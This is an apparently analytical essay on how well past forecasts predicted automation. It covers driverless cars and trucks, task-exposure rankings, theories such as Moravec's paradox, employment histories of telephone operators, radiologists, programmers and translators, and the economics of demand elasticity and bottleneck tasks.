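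The most detailed figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, up 50 per cent in a year. Waymo counted 6.0 collisions per million miles that quarter, including the slightest contact, the lowest rate in seven quarters of data. Remote staff still had to help a stopped car about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The cars had no passenger for 48 per cent of their miles, which makes each paid mile more expensive.

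Trucks are much further behind, although people find motorway driving so easy that they get bored. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) lists several failed or abandoned efforts, including TuSimple, Embark, Starsky Robotics and the truck projects at Waymo and Uber. Paxton argues that what matters for a driverless truck is how rarely it fails catastrophically, and the rare failure is far worse at high speed with a long stopping distance. Drivers also do work besides driving, such as placing the warning devices that US law requires on the road around a stopped truck.

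Aurora, the leading American developer, had said that it would haul freight without drivers by the end of 2024. It then postponed the launch to April 2025, and its trucks still had difficulty with some surface streets and roadworks, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024). In the autumn of 2025, its chief executive expected to have ten driverless trucks by the end of the year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). Early trucks carried an observer because a partner had asked for one. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora said its next model would run without one, and the company had that model on the road by the end of July.

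Aurora (2026) expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and reported hundreds of thousands of driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its system. In the second quarter it took in $2 million and lost $270 million, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's rival Kodiak, which had turned to hauling sand on closed sites, told Heavy Duty Trucking in September that the safety case for its long-haul trucks was 93 per cent complete and that it still expected to launch by the end of the year (*Kodiak*, 2026).

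Employment of heavy-truck drivers has meanwhile grown, from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2 million in 2023, according to BLS's survey of employers. Driverless trucks cannot have changed these numbers much. If each of Aurora's 200 trucks replaced three drivers because it can run through the night, they would replace 600 people, or 0.03 per cent of the occupation. Taxis are harder to judge because many ride-hailing drivers are self-employed and the survey excludes them. Anyone who avoided trucking after reading Frey and Osborne in 2013 would have missed at least 13 years of work in a growing occupation.

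### How the ranking turned over

Levy and Murnane underestimated how well machines could drive, and Frey and Osborne corrected them. But Frey and Osborne kept the older view that originality and social skill were barriers to automation, which language models overturned from 2022 onwards. Both pairs mistook the limits of the methods of their day for limits on which tasks could be automated. Levy and Murnane had hand-written rules in mind, and Frey and Osborne had the machine learning of 2013, which was good at recognising patterns but poor at producing anything new.

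Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, measured how much the ranking of work by exposure has changed since then. They used several language models to break 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small steps, such as locating a leak or recording a payment. They grouped the steps by how similar their descriptions were, compared how different exposure measures rate each group, and found that the most and least exposed groups had changed places.

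| Type of activity | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Monitoring equipment | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Planning and design | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Analysing data | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The columns measure different things, so only their rankings can be compared. Across nine groups of activities, the 2013 and 2023 rankings have a rank correlation of −0.75, although nine is a small number. Across 618 occupations, Frey and Osborne tended to give lower probabilities of automation to those in which language makes up more of the work, with a rank correlation of −0.40.

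Only the extremes of the list have swapped. Across individual occupations, the correlation between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and the 2026 index is −0.08, so an occupation's old rank is almost useless for predicting its new one. The swap is also partly a matter of definition, because Frey and Osborne had mobile robots in mind, while Eloundou's team asked only about language models and would not have counted a robot that does plumbing. Gao and Huang accept this. Their best reply is that Felten's scores, which his team produced between 2018 and 2021 without using a language model, already put the extremes in the new order. This only partly answers the objection, because Felten's list of AI applications included language modelling.

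Gao and Huang summarise the change with an identity. Let $\omega_{k,j}$ be the share of occupation *j*'s work that needs ability *k* (such as language or physical handling), $\Psi_k(t)$ how good machines are at that ability in year *t*, and $\Gamma_k(t)$ how willing institutions are to let machines use it. The exposure of the occupation is

$$S_j(t) = \sum_k \omega_{k,j}\,\Psi_k(t)\,\Gamma_k(t).$$

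In an invented example with the willingness term set to 1 throughout, an editor's work is 80 per cent language and 20 per cent physical, and a roofer's is the reverse. If forecasters rate machines at 0.2 for language and 0.7 for physical work, the editor scores 0.30 and the roofer 0.60. If they change the ratings to 0.8 and 0.1, the editor scores 0.66 and the roofer 0.24, though neither job has changed. The formula cannot forecast anything by itself, since someone still has to predict which abilities machines will acquire next.

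### Erdil's argument from evolution

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to turn Moravec's explanation into such a prediction. He first observed that evolution cannot have written human skills directly into the genome. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 250,000 times the 400 megabytes he gives for the genome. So evolution can have set only the brain's general layout, basic instincts and method of learning, and each person learns the rest during life.

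He then asks what people have that AI systems lack. He attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. He estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, or 10^23 to 10^25 over the first 30 years of life. Leading AI systems already used more computation than that in training and were trained on far more data than a person takes in. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks people still do better.

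Evolution would have produced excellent algorithms only for abilities that are old and that strongly affect survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it cannot, so selection for it was weak until human culture took off. General reasoning is too recent. This account improves on Moravec's, which considered only age and so would have predicted that communication was harder for machines than it is.

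The last step in the argument is to use differences between people to judge how long an ability has been under selection. Strong selection leaves people much alike, so an ability with a long history of selection should vary little from person to person. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can be ten times as productive as another. People tend to call a task easy when nearly everyone does it about equally well, which is why the order in which AI masters tasks surprises us. Erdil therefore expects AI to master a task sooner if the best people are far better than the typical person after equal training, and if there is plenty of data to learn from.

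He predicted early automation for the abstract parts of mathematics and science (including AI research), software engineering, writing novels, music and digital art, and parts of senior management. He expected automation to reach plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he did not expect that to protect them, since their jobs require little dexterity. His placement of mathematics and programming among the early tasks has held up well in the two years since. He acknowledged that his forecast was speculative and meant it as one signal among several.

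The second step is the most doubtful. AI systems have seen far more text than any person, but they have no comparable record of touch and movement, which every child experiences for years. Robots may therefore struggle with dexterity because they lack data, in which case its long evolutionary history explains little. The yardstick also depends on which version of a skill one measures, and that gives a forecaster a good deal of freedom. One commenter on Erdil's essay pointed out that Olympic gymnasts are far beyond what most people could reach with any amount of training. Another replied that the comparison should be with walking and running, where a healthy 30-year-old can cover a marathon in about nine hours, compared with a record of about two.

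### Whether the paradox was ever true

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the more basic complaint that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would rate a sample of all tasks by difficulty for people and for machines, then check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. AI researchers have looked only at the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses, and spend little time on tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as picking hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts.

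This selection could produce the paradox even if human and machine difficulty were unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty is 0. If researchers discuss 80 of every 100 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 5 of every 100 that are easy for both or hard for both, they discuss 85 tasks that people find easy. Of those, 80 are hard for machines, and the correlation across all discussed tasks is −0.88.

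Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in small worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks, and broke down outside them. Reasoning about open-ended situations requires common sense, which is widely considered hard for machines. It may also depend on the evolutionarily older abilities, in which case there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn easily. The paradox is also a poor reason to think physical work is safe from automation. Vision was a standard example of a hard problem until performance jumped in 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind the jump predated Moravec's book, and the missing piece was mostly the use of graphics chips to run them.

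The selection argument is strong against the popular version of the paradox. It is weaker against Erdil, who doesn't claim that human and machine difficulty are inversely related and expects them to agree after accounting for evolution. But his rule hasn't been tested systematically either. Narayanan's own expectations have held up unevenly. He called reasoning that could replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or research "very much unsolved", and said that he could be wrong. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But mathematics is a closed domain with exact rules, so that result doesn't contradict his distinction.

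He concludes that people should stop trying to predict breakthroughs, because new technology spreads slowly enough that they have time to react after it appears. Driving supports this view so far, since Waymo had been testing on public roads for more than 15 years before most policymakers took notice. The advice is less useful where adoption needs no new vehicles or changes in the law, as with software that millions of people can start using in the same week.

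### Plentiful data and cheap checking

Narayanan suggests in passing a different explanation, which may be the most useful predictor of all. A machine's success at a task depends on data and checking. Data means recorded examples of people doing the task well, which a system can learn to imitate. Checking means a fast, inexpensive and reliable way to score each attempt, which lets a system improve by trial and error and perhaps surpass the people it first imitated. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules immediately determine who won, whereas a program that writes legal arguments has no quick and accurate way to find out which are good. Levanon similarly explains the decline of clerical jobs by the fact that somebody can fully specify and check the output.

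The table compares the ranking rules on five tasks. Narayanan offers no ranking rule, so the table uses his distinction between closed domains, which have complete rules, and open ones.

| Task | Evolution (Erdil) | Closed or open (Narayanan) | Data and checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Early | Closed, so early | Early: games score themselves | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
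| Image recognition | Late | Open, so late | Early, once people have labelled enough photographs | Leap in 2012–13 |
| Translation | Fairly early | Open, so late | Much data, poor checking | Useful quality by the late 2010s |
| Proofs | Early | Closed, so early | Little formal data, excellent checking | Simple theorems by 1965, major open problems in the 2020s |
| Household robots | Late | Open, so late | Little data, slow and costly trials | Robot vacuums since 2002, general housework still very hard |

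Chess and household robots, the usual examples, don't help in choosing between the three rules because all three get them right. Image recognition is more informative. Seeing is among the oldest and most heavily selected abilities, so Erdil's rule implies that machines would master it after conversation. Instead, they learned to name the objects in photographs about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. One can defend the rule by saying that naming objects is only a small part of human vision, and that driverless cars, which need much more of it, took longer. But someone applying the rule in 2005 would probably not have made that distinction.

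Translation counts against the distinction between closed and open tasks, since ordinary language has no complete rules and machines still learned to translate it from enormous numbers of human translations. Translations are hard to score automatically, so easy checking cannot have been essential, and imitation alone got machines a long way. By contrast, few people write proofs in a form that a computer can check, but software can verify a complete formal proof with near certainty, so a system can keep trying until a proof passes.

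Proofs are also hard for any of the rules to explain. Proof was already a recent human skill, a closed domain and easy to check in 1965, yet 60 years passed between the first theorem-provers and the recent results. Those results came after language models could propose promising steps, which depended on general advances in learning and computing power that none of these rules predicts. At best, the rules predict the order in which tasks will be automated, not the dates, and that order assumes a particular way of building machines. A forecaster in 1985 who knew only hand-written programs had no reason to ask how many labelled photographs existed.

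The data-and-checking rule also looks better in hindsight than it would have at the time. Few people in 1980 saw the world's translated documents as training data. Some data also exists only because people had already decided to automate a task and so labeled photographs or paid experts to write examples, which means a forecaster who counts the data may be measuring investment. Ease of checking is probably the more reliable guide, because it depends more on the nature of the task. Driving is consistent with this. Cars can record vast numbers of miles, but the failures that matter are rare and dangerous, so engineers need years of operation to show that a system is safe.

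The evolutionary rule and the checking rule disagree about some tasks that machines have not yet mastered, and those tasks would make a fairer test than anything in the table. Erdil expected parts of senior management to be automated early because the best managers are so much better than typical ones, though he also expected a severe shortage of data there. Under the checking rule, management should be automated late, since the results of a decision can take years to appear and depend on much else. Picking mixed goods out of warehouse bins uses some of our oldest skills, so the evolutionary rule puts it late. The checking rule puts it early, because a robot can try it thousands of times a day and a camera or scale can detect whether it worked.

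## What happened to jobs once machines could do much of the work

A forecaster can correctly predict which tasks machines will be able to do and still get the number of jobs wrong. Mechanical switches replaced most American telephone operators, but the number of radiologists grew after a leading AI researcher advised hospitals to stop training them. The number of computer programmers fell much faster than the government projected, while the number of software developers, who do much of the same work, kept increasing. The number of translators rose by half in a decade when machine translation was improving quickly.

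### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected each call by hand at a switchboard. The US network carried more than 65 million calls a day, and operator was one of the most common first jobs for young women. Around 1920 AT&T, which dominated the industry, began installing mechanical switches so that customers could dial calls themselves.

When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover, according to *Adjusting to Automation*, a Broadstreet article by one of two economists who studied the change. This eliminated about 2 per cent of all jobs held by young women. The dial equipment did nearly everything an ordinary operator did, so little of the job remained.

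AT&T needed about half a century to convert the whole country to dial, and just over 60 per cent of its network had been converted by 1940. A forecaster in 1920 who expected machines to replace operators would have been right, but could have been wrong about the date by decades. Employment of switchboard operators was still falling between 1999 and 2018, when it had one of the steepest declines of any US occupation.

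The harm depended on a woman's age. The economists compared operators in cities that switched to dial telephones with operators elsewhere, measuring each group against similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Women who were already operators when dial arrived were less likely to have a job later, and those who did have one had more often moved to a lower-paid occupation. Few found other work at the telephone company, despite its public promises of retraining. Younger women, who might have become operators a few years later, were as likely to have jobs as before. Women in their twenties became typists and secretaries at similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 more often took worse-paid work in restaurants and beauty parlours. Young women did much worse where dial arrived during the Great Depression.

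Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* reports that the economist James Bessen found automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operators. That count understates technology's effect on jobs, because Bessen attributed the disappearance of telegraph operators to obsolescence instead, and an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving.

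### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected. Gans distinguishes Hinton's prediction from his advice, and the two have held up very differently.

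The prediction was partly right. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But most look for one finding in one kind of scan, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover even a modest part of a day's work. A model's accuracy can also drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

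The advice was wrong. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports that the number of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients rose 17.3 per cent, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Other counts give different totals but also show growth. Annual training places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and that by May 2026 about a fifth of radiology job advertisements had been open for more than 60 days. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis.

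Michael Handel's review for BLS shows that the number of radiologists mainly treating patients grew by about 15 per cent a decade between 2000 and 2019. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the growth after 2016 roughly correctly by extending that trend.

If hospitals had followed the advice, the last trainees would have qualified around 2022, since radiology training takes five or six years. The ACR, the radiologists' professional body, reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 per cent in 2014 to 2.5 per cent in 2022. At the 2022 rate, we estimate that four years without new radiologists would have shrunk the workforce by about a tenth, while the number of scans kept rising.

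### Programmers and software developers

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", which would have included programming. But the number of US programmers rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to a peak of more than 700,000 in the dot-com boom, according to Fortune (2025).

The number has fallen ever since, and faster than the government expected. The table compares the official projections in Handel's review and the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures with what happened.

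| Projection period | Programmers at the start | Projected for the end | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 426,700 | 414,400 | 250,300 |
| 2019–29 | 213,900 | 193,800 | 121,200 by 2024 |
| 2024–34 | 121,200 | 114,000 | Not yet known |

The bureau projected a 3 per cent fall in jobs for 2008–18, and the actual fall was 41 per cent. It projected a 9 per cent fall for 2019–29, but 43 per cent of the jobs had gone after five years. A revision of the official categories around 2019 may explain part of the second miss.

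AI cannot explain most of the decline, because the number of programmers had already halved between 2008 and 2019, before language models could write useful programs. BLS had expected a decline mainly because of offshoring. Employers had also been moving the work to software developers. The Department of Labor says on the careers site Vault that companies use technologies including AI to automate repetitive programming, and that developers increasingly do the more skilled tasks.

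The official difference between programmers and software developers is small. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers work out what users need and design the software, and programmers write the code, but some developers write the code themselves. When a company gives one person both jobs, the statistics may show one fewer programmer and one more developer, even if automation played no part.

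The official counts track jobs, not people, so they cannot show how many programmers became developers. Employers had about 305,000 fewer programmers in 2024 than in 2008, and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 software developers for 2024. Even if every lost programming job had been retitled as a developer job, those jobs would make up only 18 per cent of developers. Relabelling could therefore account for the whole decline in programmers, but most developer jobs must have come from somewhere else.

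Workers seem to use the titles loosely. *Employed full time*, a FRED series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from the government's household survey, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 325,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is nearly three times the official count of programmer jobs for that year, perhaps because people whose employers class them as developers still call themselves programmers. The household figure rose to 352,000 in 2025, still well below the 422,000 of 2022.

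Counting everyone who writes code, whatever their job title, avoids this problem. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) grouped occupations by how much programming they involve. O*NET lists mostly software design and client meetings as software developers' tasks, but Crane and Soto counted them as coders because developers report writing a lot of code. Employment in the combined group kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders did not explain the change.

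The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, about 1.4 per cent more than in 2024. In one year, it cut its projection of ten-year growth in developer jobs from 16 to 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. Programmer employment depended mostly on offshoring and changes in job title. For coders as a whole, growing demand for software has so far more than offset the hours that AI saves, although young developers have done worse than experienced ones.

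### Translators

Writers on automation in the 2010s often cited translation as a job at risk, and Handel called machine translation one of AI's most remarkable achievements of the previous 20 years. BLS nevertheless projected that the number of interpreters and translators would grow by 22 per cent between 2008 and 2018. It grew by 49 per cent, from 50,900 to 76,100, and reached 77,400 in 2019.

The likely reason is that international business needed much more translation. If software had cut the human time per document by a fifth, the amount of translation would have had to grow by 86 per cent for employment to grow by 49 per cent (0.8 × 1.86 ≈ 1.49). If software saved less time, a smaller increase would have been enough. The official category also includes interpreters, who work with people in courts and hospitals rather than translating documents.

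Growing demand determined what happened to translators' jobs up to 2019, but this is weak evidence of how excellent translation software affects the job, because machine translation became useful for many purposes only towards the end of that period and language models came later. The BLS projection of 92,900 jobs by 2029 is a fairer test of how translators fare when machines can do much of the work.

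### When cheaper work creates more work

The number of translators depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper. Demand elasticity, *e*, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. We can use it to predict how automation affects employment if we assume that labour is the only cost, automated work is free, and prices follow costs.

If a machine takes over a share *s* of the hours per unit of output, the human time per unit falls to (1 − *s*) of its old level, and so does the price. If the elasticity stays constant, customers buy more by a factor of (1 − *s*)<sup>−*e*</sup>. Human work changes by the product of the two factors:

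$$(1-s)\times(1-s)^{-e} = (1-s)^{1-e}.$$

If *s* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.5, the factor is 0.7 to the power 0.5, or 0.84, so employment falls by 16 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, the factor is 1.20, so employment rises by 20 per cent even though the machine does just as much of the work. If *e* is 1, employment stays the same because extra sales create as many hours of work as the machine saved.

| Share of the work automated | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 1.5 |
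|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −16% | 0% | +20% |
| 50% | −29% | 0% | +41% |
| 90% | −68% | 0% | +216% |

The formula stops being believable at the bottom right figure. With an elasticity of 1.5, predicted employment grows without limit as *s* approaches 1, but a machine that does all the work leaves no jobs however many customers there are. Elasticity also tends to fall as people get enough of a product. In the Industrial Revolution, better weaving machines made cloth cheaper, people bought much more of it, and factories hired more weavers. This growth could not continue once most people had all the cloth they wanted.

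The assumption that labour is the only cost also matters a great deal. If an occupation's workers account for 40 per cent of a product's cost, automating 30 per cent of their work lowers the price by only 12 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 21 per cent and employment falls by about 15 per cent, whereas employment would rise by 20 per cent if labour were the only cost. The elasticity would have to be about 2.8 to keep employment steady. Occupations that make up a small part of a product's cost are therefore less likely to gain jobs when automation makes their work cheaper.

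Radiology provides a real example, though the saving was mostly in waiting time rather than money. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. Works in Progress cites a study of Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans. In emergency departments that went digital, the typical wait for X-ray reports on patients who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors began ordering scans they would not have ordered before, such as whole-body CT for less severe injuries, and the number of images per insured American patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

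Sixty per cent more images would have required about 26 per cent more work if productivity across all imaging had risen by 27 per cent, but about 19 per cent less if it had risen by 98 per cent. Which productivity figure is closer to the truth depends on the mix of scans, but hospitals did not lay off radiologists. Faster scanners and other changes also encouraged doctors to order more scans.

Crane and Soto say we cannot know in advance how the elasticity of demand for software will affect coders' employment. If businesses want only a fixed amount of software, faster coding will reduce employment, but employment could rise if cheaper software leads businesses to commission programs that were not worth the cost before. They think an increase is more likely in the long run, because companies need time to develop new products. Slower but continuing employment growth is consistent with either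 outcome, since demand for software was rising anyway.

### Bottleneck tasks

The formula treats every hour of work as the same, but a job consists of different tasks. A bottleneck task is one that machines cannot yet do and limits the output of the whole job. Gans and fellow economist Avi Goldfarb have studied how such tasks change the effects of automation.

If a machine does the tasks that take up a share *a* of a worker's time, instantly and without error, and the other tasks still take as long for each unit of output, the worker can produce at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as much. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and doing other work. At that share, a perfect image reader would let each radiologist handle at most about 56 per cent more patients.

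Individual radiologists differ widely from the average. One reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that talking to colleagues took only 17.8 per cent of the time and that much of the remainder was teaching and hands-on procedures, which not every radiologist does. For someone who only reads scans and discusses them, reading would take about two-thirds of the time, and software that read images perfectly would roughly triple the number of scans that person could handle. Radiologists who do procedures such as threading catheters into blood vessels are much better protected from automation than those who read scans all day.

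Bottlenecks also make the remaining human work more valuable when a mistake in one task spoils the whole result. Suppose that a scan helps a patient only if the reading is right and the doctor understands the report. If the first has a 90 per cent chance and the second an 80 per cent chance, the scan helps 72 per cent of the time. If a machine raises the accuracy of the reading to 99 per cent, the scan helps 79 per cent of the time, and any further improvement in communication raises that share by a tenth more than it would have without the machine. The hospital then has a reason to give radiologists more time for communication.

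Bottlenecks protect jobs only partly. If machines do everything except tasks that take 10 per cent of a worker's time, one person can produce ten times as much, and more than half of the occupation's jobs would disappear unless demand grew at least fivefold. Once machines can do the last of those tasks, the protection ends. Employment could therefore hold steady through years of improving technology and then fall quickly.

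Historical evidence suggests that employment in an occupation depends partly on how automation is spread across its tasks. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, had a language model describe the tasks of US occupations in each decade from 1850 to 2010, then used software to compare those descriptions with the text of patents from the same period. Employment later grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more similar to new inventions. Among occupations with the same average similarity, employment grew faster in those where the inventions affected only a few tasks.

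An exposure score that averages over tasks could be identical for two jobs that automation affects differently. For example, if each job has four equally important tasks, new machines might compete with people at all four tasks in the first job, but take over two tasks completely in the second and leave the other two alone. Workers in the second job can put the freed time into the remaining tasks and become more productive, which may increase demand for them. Schmidt and colleagues use the telephone exchange as an example of the first kind and a tool that files academics' expenses as an example of the second.

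Schmidt and colleagues compare occupations with one another, so they cannot tell from their results whether technology raised or lowered total employment. The pattern they found also did not hold between 1880 and 1920, when the census changed many of its definitions of occupations. They used their model to project that AI will favour jobs with lower pay and less formal education, the reverse of the twentieth-century pattern. This projection depends on their assumption that AI will mainly automate thinking tasks that require little experience.

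### Rules, liability and slow adoption

In radiology, too, rules can keep people in a job after machines can do part of it. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA asks makers of assistive software to show that it matches products already on sale. Software that works without a doctor must meet a much higher standard, which includes rejecting any image that is blurry or outside its competence.

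Liability is a second barrier. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients. Many policies now cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, is one of the few programs cleared to work alone. Its maker had to promise to compensate clinics for the program's errors, as long as the clinics followed the instructions.

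Caution about these tools has some basis. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists did better with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of US mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics using the software did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68 per cent. Many of those who saw the marks seemed to assume that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

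People in the field disagree about how much the rules matter now. Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospital system, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that AI is not ready to do so at scale and that patients would bear the risk. If Katz is right, a change in the law could quickly reduce the number of jobs, but if the critics are right, it would have little effect until the software improves.

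Up to 2026, radiologists kept their jobs mainly because machines had taken over little of their work while the amount of work kept growing. By one estimate, only about 48 per cent of radiologists used AI in 2024. Their case loads rose 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025 as the population aged and more people gained insurance. Nobody has yet tested whether demand would grow enough to keep radiologists employed if software read most of the scans.

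Adoption in other occupations has been faster than it was for telephone switches. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite surveys in which 33 per cent of employed US adults used generative AI for their jobs in mid-2024 and 45 per cent did by the second quarter of 2026. The share using computers at work rose from 25 per cent in 1984 to 46 per cent in 1993. Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their staff, with 24 per cent of US employers using it in any part of the business by October 2026. A worker asking a chatbot for help is also a smaller change than an employer reorganising a department around it.

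### Why losses show up before new jobs

Even when automation eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys, the losses tend to come first. A company that already has a product and customers can use AI to answer support requests with fewer people almost immediately. Someone who uses AI to start a new company still has to finish the product and find buyers before hiring anyone. Payroll data make the gains appear even later, because they record job cuts promptly but do not count a founder working without a salary.

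Esposito and Zhang, who work for the AI company micro1, looked for this pattern in the computer era. US firms founded before 1978 employed 5.7 million fewer people in 1998 than in 1978, while firms founded in 1978 or later employed 43 million more. By 1998 the newer firms had 42 per cent of all payroll jobs. This comparison exaggerates the role of technology, because old firms close and new ones open in any 20-year period.

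Their comparison between industries is more informative. It gives fairly good evidence that industries more exposed to automation patents had lost more jobs at their older firms by 1982. The additional loss was about 5 per cent of the industry's 1978 employment for each standard deviation of exposure. Newer firms in those industries seemed to make up about two-thirds of the shortfall by 1998, but the evidence for this is only suggestive, because the estimate was so uncertain that the true gain could have been zero.

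The speed of change also affects the size of the dip. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden 50 per cent improvement in AI's efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, and hours take about three years to recover. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most about 0.2 per cent, which is too small for payroll statistics to detect.

In US data up to the first quarter of 2026, industries more exposed to language models show no extra job losses and no extra jobs at newly opened workplaces. Esposito and Zhang's slow-adoption model predicts this result, but they note that it would also occur if AI had no effect on employment. They expect any effect to appear in the hiring of new workers for exposed jobs before it appears in industry totals. They cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more new companies in industries where AI helps most with starting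 a business, but many of those companies have few or no employees. Events followed the same order when machines replaced telephone operators. The women who worked the switchboards lost their jobs, and most of the benefit of the new typing and secretarial jobs went to women who had never been operators.

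## How much AI research and engineering AI can do now

Evidence of how far AI has taken over the work of building AI comes from controlled experiments, tests of AI systems and companies' own records. Official job counts cannot show this, because they include the people who do this work in much larger occupations, such as software developers, and because a researcher who hands most of the coding to an AI agent (a system that works through a task by itself, running code and using other software) still counts as one researcher. Estimates of how many times faster work gets done with AI than without it run from below 1 (a slowdown) to about 3. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured.

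### The work, task by task

Epoch AI proposed a task list to replace O*NET's vague one, with six categories that follow the research cycle. The fourth, for example, covers monitoring training runs for problems and correcting them, keeping large computer clusters working and in use, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch's staff split a task in two whenever they thought AI might master its parts at very different times. They described decisions that need "taste" in more detail, such as whether to try a promising training method at larger scale, because people disagree about those.

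The staff's automation ratings go from 0 to 5. Take, for example, the task of watching a training run. At level 1, an engineer occasionally asks a chatbot what an error message means. At level 2, AI draws charts, but the engineer watches the run and checks everything. At level 3, AI traces the cause of a fault and the engineer decides what to do. At level 4, an agent looks after the run overnight and the engineer approves its repairs in the morning.

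Epoch's staff want such a list because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small language model, for example, is easier to test than coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. With a task list, someone who sees a benchmark score rise can check which parts of the job the benchmark covers. The staff also name some weaknesses. Nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply, and some tasks, such as writing memos, may disappear because AI systems might not need them. AI could also make progress in ways unlike anything human researchers do.

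The ratings are opinions, but OpenAI has published success rates for its own agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model for its users). Both kinds of task are engineering, so a single average success rate would hide the difference between them.

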